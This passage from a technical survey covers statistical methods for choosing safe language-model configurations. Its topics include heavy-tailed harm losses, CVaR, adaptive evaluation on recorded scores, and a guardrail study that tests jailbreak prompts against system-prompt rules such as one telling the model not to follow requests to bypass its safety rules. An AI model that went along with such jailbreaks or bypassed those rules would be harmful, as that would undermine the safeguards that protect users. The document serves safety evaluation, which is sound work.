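B's average squared loss is 1,000, so c must be at least that. With c = 1,000, Glynn and Juneja's simplest method would cap losses at about 5,600 and run 91 billion tests on each configuration. Glynn and Juneja also adapt a method by Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi that raises the cap as testing goes on and uses a sharper inequality. Its formula gives about 11 million tests on each configuration to separate A from B. Both figures are far above the 300,000 tests that would usually be enough to expose B.

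Someone also has to supply the value of c. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, point out that the data can't determine it without further assumptions, because two distributions can look almost identical while their moments differ enormously. In finance, long records give some idea of how heavy the tails of stock returns are, and in computer simulations the model may imply a bound. Where neither is available, Agrawal et al. suggest estimating the moment from the observed data and increasing it by a generous factor, while accepting that this may occasionally fail. It would usually fail for B, because after 10,000 tests the observed average squared loss is zero 90% of the time, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

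A slightly wrong bound can also make a method perform badly. In *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020) simulated ten options, five of them with heavy-tailed losses. A method with correct information about the moments and gaps did well. It did very poorly after they changed the power from 1.9 to 2, the moment bound from 0.057 to 0.05, and the assumed gap from 0.45 to 0.6. By their formula, these changes lower the cap from about 13 to 7. The lower cap leaves out much of the heavy-tailed options' losses, so they look safer than they are. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan restored nearly all of the lost performance by adding to the wrong cap a term that grows slowly with the budget.

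### The price of knowing nothing about the tails

Kagrecha and colleagues also study fixed-budget methods that must work for any losses, as long as the loss raised to some power slightly above one has a finite average. Such methods exist, and their chance of error goes to zero as the budget grows. But on some problems it can't fall exponentially, whereas the error of Successive Rejects does when scores are bounded.

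The proof uses two options, the better of which has a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as x to the power −a, for some a greater than 1. If we multiply that option's probability of every loss above a large threshold b by b to the power a − 0.5, the chance of such a loss becomes roughly 1/√b. This is still tiny, so it takes many tests to notice the change, yet those losses now add at least about √b to the average. As b grows, the altered option becomes arbitrarily worse but harder to tell from the original, so a method that eventually gets both cases right must learn slowly.

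This result depends on heavy tails. If all the losses are light-tailed, a fixed-budget method's error can fall exponentially even when nothing more is known about them. Light tails alone aren't enough for fixed-confidence methods, because they have to certify their answer.

Kagrecha and colleagues compare three ways of estimating each option's loss within Successive Rejects:

- With the ordinary average, the error falls only as a power of the budget when tails are heavy.
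- A truncated average ignores losses above a threshold that rises as the number of tests n grows. They set the threshold at n to the power q, where q is between 0 and 1, and the error then falls roughly as exp(−γT^(1−q)), where γ depends on the problem.
- The median of means splits the tests into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. One freak loss can then spoil only one group. With groups of size n to the power q, the error falls at the same kind of rate.

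For example, suppose the error is 1% and the developer doubles the budget. Ignoring constants, the error would fall to 0.01% with exponential decline, to about 0.06% with truncation at q = 0.3, and only to about 0.6% with the ordinary average and a tail power of a = 1.8.

Simulations unrelated to safety compared two robust estimates, truncation and the median of means, with the ordinary average. With ten heavy-tailed options, both made markedly fewer mistakes than the ordinary average. With ten light-tailed options, truncation did about as well as the ordinary average, and the median of means did worse.

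However, the robust estimates can be misleading when disasters are rare. Suppose the developer runs a million tests on B and splits them into 25 groups of 40,000. B causes about ten disasters, and its ordinary average is usually close to the true 0.1. But each group has a 67% chance of containing no disaster, so about 96% of the time the median of the 25 averages is zero and the developer rates B as perfectly safe despite the disasters in the tests.

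Truncation with q = 0.3 fails in the same way. After a million tests its threshold is 63, so every loss of 10,000 counts as zero. The threshold doesn't reach 10,000 until about 20 trillion tests. Which losses are truncated also depends on the unit of measurement, because a developer who recorded the same losses in units of 10,000 would never truncate anything.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which apply only once the budget is large enough. For truncation with q = 0.3 and the numbers in this example, the required budget is above 10¹⁷ tests by Kagrecha and colleagues' formula. They saw the same bias in their simulations. Robust estimates understate the losses of heavy-tailed options, which helps when the best option has the heaviest tail and hurts when it has the lightest. In safety testing, the bias makes it more likely that a heavy-tailed configuration is chosen, which is the dangerous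 mistake.

### Other ways around the problem

Li, Fan and Hong (2025), in *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*, prove a more encouraging result for simple methods. These methods repeatedly test the option with the highest observed average plus a bonus, where the bonus shrinks as that option gets more tests. They then choose the option tested most. Even if the losses have heavy tails, a budget proportional to the number of options keeps the chance of a correct choice from falling to zero as that number grows, provided that all variances stay below a fixed limit and the best option leads by a fixed margin.

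"Above zero" is a weak guarantee for a developer who will deploy the winner. B also satisfies the assumption, with a variance of about 1,000, but satisfying it does not make B's disasters appear sooner.

Li and colleagues also report that, in earlier experiments by others, methods designed for normally distributed scores often worked despite heavy tails when there were fewer than about 20 options, but lost much of their accuracy with around 500. A developer with dozens of configurations falls between these cases. When a fixed budget is split among more configurations, each gets fewer tests, so a single extreme result shifts a configuration's average more.

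*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) replaces the moment bound with a limit on how much of an option's average reward can come from rare events not yet seen in testing. It studies a related problem in which every test counts toward the total reward, so the learner tries to use poor options as little as possible. An event with a small probability p has typically not happened after about 1/p tests, and the results seen by then have some standard error. An option is "visible" if, for every event with a probability up to some limit q, the part of the option's average reward that comes from the event is at most a fixed multiple, a, of that standard error.

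A learner given a and q can do nearly as well as one who knows the moments, provided its best option is visible. Do and Nguyen also prove a converse, that for every distribution that violates a matching condition, any strategy that keeps its exploration within a fixed allowance does very badly on some problem.

This doesn't solve the developer's problem, because the condition limits hidden gains but not hidden losses. A learner who overlooks a rare disaster keeps using the option until the disaster happens, and then reconsiders. A developer who chooses a configuration once, before deployment, gets no such correction during testing. Monitoring after deployment could provide one, but only after users have been harmed.

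One could rewrite the condition to limit hidden losses. B would then fail it for any q of one in 100,000 or more, because B's results are all zero until the first disaster and so have no spread. The learner would also still need outside knowledge, because Do and Nguyen prove that when a and q are unknown, no strategy achieves their main guarantee on every problem with a visible best option.

### Choosing by the worst cases

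A developer might care more about how bad the worst cases are than about the average loss. Two measures from finance describe this. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the loss that a configuration stays at or below in a share α of cases. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1−α of cases. Analysts usually set α at 95% or 99%.

CVaR is more popular than VaR because VaR ignores how large the losses beyond it are. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) mentions another defect of VaR. The VaR of two combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, so diversification can appear to increase risk.

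The table shows how several measures rank A and B.

| Measure | A | B | Which looks safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.1 | A |
| Harm rate | 1% | 0.001% | B |
| VaR at 99.9% | 1 | 0 | B |
| CVaR at 95% | 0.2 | 2 | A |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 1 | 100 | A |
| Average loss, capped at 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | B |

At the 95% level, both CVaR figures are exactly 20 times the average loss. This holds for any configuration that causes harm in fewer than 5% of cases, because the worst 5% then includes every harmful response. Choosing among such configurations by CVaR is therefore the same as choosing by average loss. When responses are labeled only as harmful or not, CVaR can also lose information. In the running example, the 4% configuration has a CVaR of 0.8 at the 95% level, but the other seven all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot rank them against each other.

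CVaR does change the choice when harms are common and differ in size. Suppose one configuration causes a loss of 1 in 30% of cases, and another causes a loss of 4 in 5% of cases. The second has a lower average loss (0.2 against 0.3) but a higher CVaR at 95% (4 against 1).

The developer has to raise α to make CVaR focus on rare harms, which leaves fewer results to average. With 1,000 tests, the estimate uses the worst 50 results at the 95% level, 10 at 99%, and 1 at 99.9%. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) adapts Successive Rejects to drop the option with the highest estimated CVaR in each phase. Its error bound for light-tailed losses contains the budget multiplied by 1−α. At the 95% level, 8,000 tests therefore count as about 400, apart from a constant that depends on the problem.

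Estimating CVaR takes many tests even when scores are bounded. The inequality Kagrecha and colleagues use for bounded scores would require about 420,000 tests to estimate the 95% CVaR of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 740 for an ordinary average. The inequality for CVaR is loose, so the real difference is smaller.

CVaR doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem either. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja show that moving a tiny probability to an extremely large loss raises CVaR as easily as the average. Finding the option with the lowest CVaR therefore takes infinitely many tests on average, unless the developer knows a moment bound. Finding the option with the lowest VaR requires no assumption about the tails because VaR doesn't depend on the size of the largest losses, which is also why VaR ranks B as the safer configuration.

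No rule exists for choosing α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to avoid harmful outputs at an adjustable CVaR level. It calls the choice of level a "nontrivial calibration problem" and suggests estimating α from people's observed decisions.

### A CVaR comparison of eleven language models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to social harm, using 901 sensitive prompts and eleven language models released by 2025. Three language models, two of them among the eleven tested, judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. A formula combined these judgments into a harm score between 0 and 1, and each model's 95% CVaR was the average score on roughly its worst 45 prompts.

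On the 0-to-1 scale, ten of the eleven models had a CVaR between 0.96 and 1, so the measure hardly distinguished them. Abhishek and colleagues therefore converted each score H to −ln(1−H), which spreads out the values near 1. The CVaR then ranged from 1.7 to 8.4. Two models that had scored 0.994 now scored 5.3 and 5.7.

Abhishek and colleagues' table gives only limited support for their conclusion that averages conceal large differences in worst-case behavior. Ranking the models by average converted score gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, except that two neighbors change places, and a developer would have picked the same model using either measure. The highest average is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

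They also found that many neighboring models were statistically indistinguishable, and recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them strictly. Tiers also suit configurations of one model, which are likely to differ less than eleven separate models do. Their scores, like plain harm rates, may also favor models that refuse more often.

Abhishek and colleagues present the scores as reliable only for ordering responses from less to more harmful. But an average over the worst cases also depends on the distances between scores, which the logarithmic conversion sets. A different conversion could keep the same order of responses and still rank the models differently.

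### Whether to cap severity

The simplest way to satisfy the theorems is to score severity on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. Every guarantee for bounded scores then applies, but only to the capped score. If the developer gives a loss of 1 a score of 1 and a loss of 10,000 a score of 10, A averages 0.01 and B averages 0.0001. The methods will reliably choose B, even though its true expected loss is ten times A's. In this example, any cap below 1,000 reverses the true order.

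A higher cap leaves out less of the harm but requires more tests. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of tests needed for a given precision grows as the square of the cap, so raising the cap from 10 to 1,000 requires 10,000 times as many. The developer can't work out how much harm a particular cap leaves out without a moment bound, and capping was supposed to make that bound unnecessary.

Severity scores for language models also differ from the losses in the theorems because the developer usually assigns them. A sandbox test may show that a response contains weapon instructions, but it can't show how many people would be hurt. Someone has to decide whether to score that response as 10, 10,000 or a billion. This choice largely determines how heavy the tail is, and more testing can't show whether it was right.

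A cap is harmless when it matches a real limit. If a model handles refunds and the payment system blocks any refund above $100, the theorems apply to the actual losses, because no single refund can lose more than the cap. A developer can sometimes create such a limit, for instance by restricting what an agent may spend or delete, which reduces both the danger and the number of tests required. There is no comparable limit on the damage from a response that helps someone build a weapon.

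The developer can leave harms of that kind out of the average and count them separately, with their own limit on how often they may occur. A mild harm can then never offset a catastrophic one, and the developer doesn't have to assign a numerical severity to the catastrophe. The theorems still hold because the count uses a harmful-or-not label, but rare harms again require many tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a configuration produces catastrophic responses less than once in 100,000 tests takes about 300,000 tests with no catastrophic responses.

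## Tests of these methods on recorded language-model scores

The proven bounds are too loose to show which method a developer should use, so researchers have tested the methods on real scores. They run every candidate on every question once and record the results in a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each question. The candidate with the highest average is the winner. The table is then hidden from the selection method, which uses some of its budget for each entry it reveals, and the researchers check how soon it identifies the winner. Because the scores are already recorded, they can repeat the selection hundreds of times with little extra computation.

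Zhou and colleagues applied this replay design to language-model selection in 2024, using six tables whose rows were models, prompts or decoding settings. Filling one table meant running 205 prompts on 784 school mathematics questions, which took 78 hours of GPU time. For another, scoring 153 models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, would cost almost $800.

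Nearly all the experiments in this section measured how accurate or how good the answers were. Only one included a score for harmlessness.

### How UCB-E chooses the next test

The simpler of Zhou and colleagues' two methods, UCB-E, comes from Audibert and colleagues' 2010 paper. It gives each candidate an optimistic score,

x̄ + √(a/n),

where x̄ is the candidate's average on the n questions it has answered and a is a constant. The method tests the candidate with the highest optimistic score on a random question that the candidate hasn't answered yet. When the budget runs out, it picks the highest plain average. A weak candidate soon gets no more tests, because its bonus shrinks until it can't make up for the low average.

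To compare harm rates, a developer would subtract the bonus from each configuration's estimated rate and test the configuration with the lowest result. If the estimates were accurate and a = 1, the value Zhou and colleagues used, UCB-E would give about 6,200 of the running example's 8,000 tests to the 4% configuration and 935 to the 6% one. Splitting those tests evenly between the two would reduce the standard error of the difference in their harm rates by more than a third.

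Zhou and colleagues report that their methods find the best candidate with 5–15% of the full evaluation. In their more detailed results, the share ranges from just under 5% for the easiest table to more than 20% for the hardest. On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, their methods needed 8% of the table and the baselines needed 80–90%. But all three baselines chose their tests at random, so the comparison doesn't show that UCB-E is better than an elimination schedule.

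The percentages also depend on how many questions the table has. A method that needs an average of 100 questions per candidate uses 10% of a table with 1,000 questions and 1% of one with 10,000. The number of tests is therefore more useful to a developer. On the hardest table, 20% is about 32,000 tests, or 157 per prompt.

### The guarantee on the hardest table

The hardest table is the one with 205 prompts and 784 questions. Its H1, the sum of 1/Δ² over all prompts except the best, is 107,445. For m candidates and T tests, Zhou and colleagues' theorem puts UCB-E's chance of a wrong choice at no more than

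2Tm × exp(−(T − m)/(18 × H1)),

provided that a is set to (25/36)(T − m)/H1.

A full evaluation takes 205 × 784 = 160,720 tests. With that many tests, the exponential is 0.92 and the factor in front of it is about 66 million, so the bound on the chance of error is about 61 million. A bound above 1 gives no information, yet by this point the developer has seen every score and knows the winner for certain. The bound falls to 5% only at about 52 million tests, more than 300 times the size of the table. Even on the easiest table, where H1 is 966, the bound after a full evaluation is about 31,000.

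The theorem is this weak because it covers every set of scores with the same H1 and doesn't account for the limited number of questions. H1 is still useful for comparing tables, since Zhou and colleagues found that their methods needed a steadily smaller share of the table as H1 fell.

H1 also gives a range for the winner's lead over its closest rival. Gaps in this table are multiples of 1/784, so a single rival two questions behind the winner would contribute about 154,000 to H1, more than the actual total. The winner must therefore lead by at least three questions. A similar calculation shows that it leads by at most 34.

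A lead of three questions would be very weak evidence that a prompt would also do better on new questions. If two prompts disagree on 20% of questions, the difference between their scores on a fresh set of 784 has a standard error of about 12 questions. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by also accepting near-winners. Depending on the version of the analysis, a choice counts as correct if its accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the winner's, within 1 percentage point, or not significantly different from it.

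### Five tests per prompt

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used much smaller budgets in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. Their framework, TRIPLE, selects prompts using existing fixed-budget methods, mainly Sequential Halving and Continuous Rejects. They measured the accuracy of the chosen prompt on test questions, not how often the method found the best prompt.

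With 30 candidate prompts and 150 tests, Sequential Halving chose prompts that were on average 15% more accurate than those chosen by uniform allocation, with both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For Continuous Rejects, the gain was 12% with GPT-3.5 and 16% with Llama 2. These are relative gains on 12 of the 47 tasks. Shi and colleagues chose those 12 to avoid tasks where nearly all the prompts were perfect or nearly all were useless, since selection can make little difference there.

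The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. At ten tests per prompt, Continuous Rejects was 9.7% ahead of uniform allocation, and at 30 all the methods did about equally well.

Two other versions of TRIPLE use embeddings, which represent each prompt as a list of numbers so that similar prompts have similar lists. One version groups similar prompts and first looks for the best group. The other learns to predict a prompt's accuracy from its embedding. Both can choose among 150 prompts with only 100 tests, so some prompts are never tested. Skipping tests this way would be risky for safety, because adding one sentence to a system prompt may create a loophole while barely changing the embedding.

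Budgets this small work only when successes and failures are both common. With 30 prompts and 150 tests, Sequential Halving has five rounds of 30 tests, so it drops half the prompts after testing each one once. If 30 safety configurations each had a harm rate of 5%, the first round would produce one or two harmful responses on average, and the method would then drop 15 configurations, nearly all of them chosen at random.

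### Giving every survivor the same questions

UCB-E picks questions separately for each candidate. After 100 tests each on a table of 784 questions, two candidates have on average 13 questions in common, so the difference between their scores depends partly on which of them got easier questions.

Suppose prompt A answers 70% of questions correctly and prompt B answers 66%, with this overlap:

| | B right | B wrong |
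| --- | --- | --- |
| **A right** | 64% | 6% |
| **A wrong** | 2% | 28% |

If the developer tests each prompt on its own 200 random questions, the difference between the two scores has a variance of (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.34)/200. Its standard error is therefore 4.7 percentage points, and the worse prompt scores higher about 20% of the time.

If both prompts get the same 200 questions, the 92% of questions on which they agree have no effect on the difference between their scores. The variance of that difference is the share of disagreements minus the squared gap, divided by the number of questions, or (0.08 − 0.04²)/200. The standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the worse prompt comes out ahead only about 2% of the time. Testing the prompts on separate questions would take more than five times as many tests to reach the same precision.

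*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), a version of Successive Rejects that tests all the surviving models on the same questions. Its guarantee is stronger when the models' answers are more alike, and it has no constants to tune. On 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had a lower average error rate than every method it was compared with and needed the smallest budget in the worst case. The paper reports that it cut the cost of finding the best model by up to a factor of three.

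Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, show that an elimination method can rank systems poorly when questions differ in difficulty. They replayed about 290,000 human ratings of machine translations and scored each method on how well it reproduced the full ranking, with mistakes near the top counting most and 1 meaning perfect agreement. With the texts in random order, Successive Rejects scored 0.949 and uniform allocation 0.924. With the easiest texts first, Successive Rejects fell to 0.749, below uniform allocation's 0.873, because the best systems survived longest and so reached the hardest texts, which lowered their averages.

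Zouhar and colleagues corrected most of this with a simple model in which each score is the system's quality plus the text's difficulty plus noise. Estimating the difficulties and filling in the missing scores raised Successive Rejects to 0.912. A developer running a safety test can avoid the problem by comparing configurations only on prompts given to all of them.

Shared prompts help less when harm is rare. Suppose two configurations have harm rates p and 2p, and every prompt that defeats the safer one also defeats the other. The developer then needs only one prompt that defeats only the worse configuration, and about 3/p tests on each will find one 95% of the time. For p = 1 in 10,000, each configuration needs 30,000 tests instead of the 81,000 needed with separate prompts. The real reduction would be smaller, because a model that samples its words at random may fail on a prompt once and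 handle it safely the next time.

### Predicting the missing scores

Similar answers also make it possible to predict scores without running the tests. Zhou and colleagues' other method, UCB-E-LRF, approximates each score in the table by multiplying one number for the candidate by another for the question. If the hardest table followed this pattern exactly, 988 scores would be enough to reconstruct all 160,720 of its entries.

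Real tables follow the pattern only roughly, so the method also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After testing a random 5% of the table, it fits the pattern 64 times, leaving out different scores each time, and treats disagreement among the 64 predictions as uncertainty. It then tests the most promising candidate on the questions where its predictions are least certain. This saved about 10% of the table compared with UCB-E on the harder tables, but UCB-E was better by 2–3% on the easier ones.

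But predictions can be systematically wrong, and the developer may then confidently choose the wrong candidate. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) introduces PULSE, a method that prevents this by using real scores to correct the predictions. If the predictions put a model's accuracy at 70%, but its real scores on randomly chosen questions average 5 points below the predicted ones, the corrected estimate is 65%. Because PULSE picks the questions at random, its estimates are right on average however bad the predictions are.

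Good predictions make the estimate more precise. If the correlation between predicted and real scores is ρ, the best use of the predictions multiplies the estimate's variance by at most 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by about half, and one of 0.3 by only 9%. PULSE estimates how much weight to give the predictions, and is designed to give them little or none when they are uninformative.

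Tolochinsky and colleagues built contests between 1,000 models in which the best model led by 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer tests than UCB-E to identify the best model in 95% of runs. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worst in every contest, even compared with making no predictions.

This seems to contradict the success of UCB-E-LRF, which also averages real and predicted scores without a correction. But an experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the method's advantage on the hardest table came largely from testing the questions whose predicted scores were most uncertain. When they kept the predicted averages but went back to choosing questions at random, the method did much worse on that table.

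PULSE learned each question's characteristics from the answers of about 2,200 older models, all of which had answered every question. A developer would need similar records of how earlier configurations responded to the same attack prompts. If harm is rare, those records are nearly all zeros, and a model fitted to them will tend to predict that every configuration is safe on every prompt. PULSE would give such predictions no weight and rely on the tests alone, while a method without the correction would report that all the configurations were safe.

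### Putting a price on each test

The methods so far count every test equally, but a test on a large model can cost many times more than one on a small model. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) introduces GittinsEval, which accounts for these costs and also determines when to stop testing. It starts with a rough estimate of each candidate's accuracy and updates that estimate after each batch of questions.

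GittinsEval then calculates a Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, for each candidate. The index is the score at which a guaranteed alternative would make further tests on the candidate not worth the budget they use. It is high for candidates that look good, are still uncertain, or need little of the budget to test. GittinsEval tests the candidate with the highest index and stops when that candidate has already answered every question.

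The developer can also ask for a recommendation at any time. GittinsEval then picks the candidate with the highest estimated accuracy minus one standard deviation, which guards against choosing one that scored well by luck on a few questions.

Xie and colleagues replayed recorded scores from three of Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks and from 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 1,500 combinations of model and prompt for each subject. GittinsEval often found a candidate nearly as accurate as the best one using 1–2% of the budget for a full evaluation, and its stopping rule usually took effect at 1–10%. It most clearly outperformed UCB-E and SySRs on MMLU, which had many candidates. On subjects with few questions, older Bayesian optimization methods sometimes did slightly better.

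These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The best-performing version took its starting guess from the average scores in the tables it was tested on, which a developer wouldn't have in advance. Xie and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to choose the batch sizes and the price of a test. Their proof that the allocation and stopping rule are optimal holds only if scores follow their normal-distribution model and the configuration finally chosen must have been tested on every question.

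In safety testing, the result would depend heavily on the price assigned to each test. In the experiments where all tests cost the same, one test was priced at 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose a developer kept that price while choosing between two configurations with harm rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000. Choosing the safer one lowers the harm rate by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth one test, but telling the two apart takes about 81,000 tests on each. The price would have to be about 160,000 times lower for the comparison to be worth running. Setting the price therefore means deciding how much preventing a harmful response is worth.

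### Spending a budget on judges

A language-model judge may give the same response different scores when asked twice. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a fixed number of calls to the judge among K responses so as to keep the largest error in any response's average score small. Each call goes to the response with the highest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores for it and n is the number of calls so far. The calls end up in proportion to the variances, as in the earlier rule for estimating every harm rate equally well. With B calls in all, every average is then within

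√(2 × Σσ² × ln(2K/δ)/B)

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

The practical version first calls the judge a few times on every response to estimate the unknown variances, and it keeps these estimates cautiously high. On a set of rated chatbot answers, it needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same largest error. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different prices and variances.

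A developer comparing configurations needs an accurate average over many responses, which requires dividing the calls differently. The error of that average is smallest when the number of calls for each response is proportional to its σ. A response with 100 times the variance of another should therefore get 10 times as many calls, not 100.

If people do the judging, it may be better to choose which prompts they label. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for selecting the questions whose labels will reveal most about which model is best. Across 151 models and six benchmarks, this cut labeling costs by up to 59.62%. Zouhar and colleagues warn that human raters may change their standards during adaptive testing, because they see increasingly good output as the weak systems drop out. People labeling harmful responses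 could become stricter in the same way.

### From accuracy to harm

*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) includes the experiment closest to a safety test. In one of its six tasks, reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, score responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method must choose one of 20 prompts and how many responses, up to 32, to generate before keeping the best one.

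The method is a version of Sequential Halving that reuses its results. For example, a test that generates 32 responses also counts as four tests that generate eight each. On all six tasks and at nearly every budget, the method or a faster variant did significantly better than uniform allocation and three other standard methods. The method found good settings with as few as 5,000 responses.

This is some evidence that elimination works when harmlessness is part of the score. But the score was a weighted sum of helpfulness, harmlessness and cost, so a sufficiently helpful prompt could win despite being less harmless. The score also measured the average harmlessness of the responses, not how often a dangerous one appeared.

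Mahmud and colleagues recorded 128 responses for each pair of prompt and query, so their replay includes some of the randomness in the model's answers, which a table with one score per question leaves out. Rare outputs are still mostly missing. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of being among the 128 recorded for a given pair, and if it wasn't recorded, it can't appear in the replay.

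A replay also has a known best candidate, because only the questions in the table count. A method that reveals the whole table is certain to find it, but a developer choosing for future prompts could still choose the wrong candidate even after running every test question.

When harms are rare, the table may not show a single best configuration. Suppose a developer fills a table with 48 configurations, the number in Abdulkadir's guardrail study, and 1,000 prompts, and each configuration responds harmfully to around 1 in 10,000 prompts. The 48,000 tests would produce about five harmful responses, and about 43 configurations would tie with none. Any of the 43 would count as a correct choice in a replay, so a method could score almost 90% by choosing at random.

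For harms that occur in several percent of responses, a developer could usefully replay uniform allocation, Successive Rejects and SySRs on a table of scores from earlier configurations, recorded with its own prompts and judge. This would show how often each method chooses well at the planned budget. Each replay should draw its test prompts from one half of the table and score the chosen configuration on the other half, so that a method isn't rewarded for choosing a configuration that scored well on the test prompts only by chance.

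## Comparisons of system prompts, filters and decoding settings

Few published studies compare dozens of safety configurations for a single model. Abdulkadir's study comes closest to the developer's problem, and its appendix gives results for 47 of the 48 configurations, which is enough to check how well the tests could rank them. Unlike most of the experiments discussed so far, those below measured harmful responses or refusals rather than task accuracy.

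### Forty-eight guardrail configurations

Abdulkadir used one small open-weight model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and varied its system prompt and the filter on its responses. The system prompt could include any of four passages. JB1 told the model not to follow requests to bypass its safety rules, and JB2 told it not to go along with role-play that simulates an unsafe system. MW1 prohibited malicious software in general terms, and MW2 gave more concrete patterns for refusing to write it. The filter was a classifier with three modes, "none", "mild" and "strict".

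Each configuration received the same 150 prompts: 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and 50 harmless requests. Without safety passages or a filter, the classifier labeled as harmful 48% of the responses to malware requests, 98% of the responses to jailbreaks and 42% of the responses to harmless requests.

Across the 47 configurations, the malware rate ranged from 38% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. A rate of 47% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of 7.1 points, so if every configuration were equally safe and had its own 50 prompts, chance alone would produce more spread than Abdulkadir observed. The observed spread may be smaller because all the configurations shared the same prompts, which cancels some of the variation. But sharing prompts helps little with predicting how the configurations would handle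 new malware requests, so the grid is barely useful for ranking them.

Abdulkadir also searched the same 48 configurations with Optuna, a software library that proposes settings based on the scores of earlier ones. The malware and jailbreak rates each made up 40% of the score, and the rate for harmless requests and the response time each made up 10%. Optuna ran 24 trials with ten prompts from each dataset, and Abdulkadir then retested the five best configurations on all 150 prompts. The best of the five was about as good as the best configuration from the grid, and Abdulkadir reports that finding it took roughly a tenth as many evaluations.

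The 24 trials used 720 tests, a tenth of the grid's 7,200, but the retests used another 750, so the total was 1,470 and the saving was about fivefold. Abdulkadir didn't compare Optuna with random search, which would have been a strong baseline here. A developer who tried 24 of the 48 configurations at random would include at least one of the five best about 98% of the time. Identifying it would be harder, because a malware rate measured on ten prompts has a standard error of 16 points, but Optuna's trials had the same problem.

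### Comparing settings instead of configurations

The grid is more informative about individual settings than about individual configurations. Sixteen configurations have no filter, and another sixteen combine the same system prompts with the mild filter. Averaging each group gives a malware rate based on 800 tests, compared with 50 for a single configuration.

| Filter | Malware | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
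| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.9% | 98.0% | 39.3% |
| Mild | 43.5% | 89.8% | 22.6% |
| Strict | 47.5% | 92.4% | 28.1% |

The malware rate is 6.4 points lower with the mild filter than with no filter. It is lower for 13 of the 16 system prompts and the same for the other three. This pattern is hard to see in the list of individual configurations.

Averaging also guards against generalizing from a single configuration. Abdulkadir illustrates the effect of filtering with the configuration without safety passages, where the strict filter lowered the malware rate from 48% to 38%. Across the 15 system prompts with results for both modes, the average rate fell by only 2.7 percentage points, and the rate rose for four of them.

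A factorial design tests every combination of settings, or a balanced selection of them, so each test contributes to the estimate for every setting. If a developer divides 8,000 tests among 48 configurations, each configuration gets only about 167, but each optional passage in the system prompt is present in 4,000 tests and absent from the other 4,000. At harm rates near 5%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points for the difference between two individual configurations and 0.5 points for the difference between including and omitting a passage.

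The next table applies the same averaging to the system-prompt passages. It shows how many percentage points higher or lower the malware rate was when the system prompt included each passage.

| Passage | No filter | Mild filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JB1 (don't bypass the rules) | +5.3 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| JB2 (don't go along with role-play) | −3.8 | −3.5 | −4.9 |
| MW1 (no malware) | +1.8 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
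| MW2 (how to refuse malware requests) | +1.3 | 0.0 | +1.1 |

The two passages about malware didn't reduce the malware rate, while the one about role-play was associated with a lower rate in all three modes. JB1 was associated with a higher rate when there was no filter and made almost no difference otherwise. If that difference between modes is real, the settings interact, and the weighted sums in Bian and Tan's method don't account for interactions.

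However, these small effects were measured on only 50 malware prompts. The mild filter's 6.4-point difference amounts to about three prompts. Even if the filter never made a response worse, that difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points as an estimate of the filter's effect on new malware requests. The 800 tests in each mode don't solve this, because they repeat the same 50 prompts 16 times.

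A developer with more malware requests could give each of the 16 system prompts its own 50 and run each set with all three filters. The same number of tests would then cover 800 different requests, and the standard error of the filter's effect would fall to about 0.9 points. But comparisons between system prompts would no longer be paired.

Testing more thresholds for a filter like Abdulkadir's doesn't require extra runs of the model. The classifier reads a finished response and either keeps it or replaces it, so a developer can record each response once and apply every threshold to it later. In Abdulkadir's tests, generating a response took about eight seconds and filtering it took about a tenth of a second. Recording the responses once would reduce the grid from 7,200 generated responses to 2,400, and Optuna's saving from fivefold to about 1.6-fold.

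### One classifier as both filter and judge

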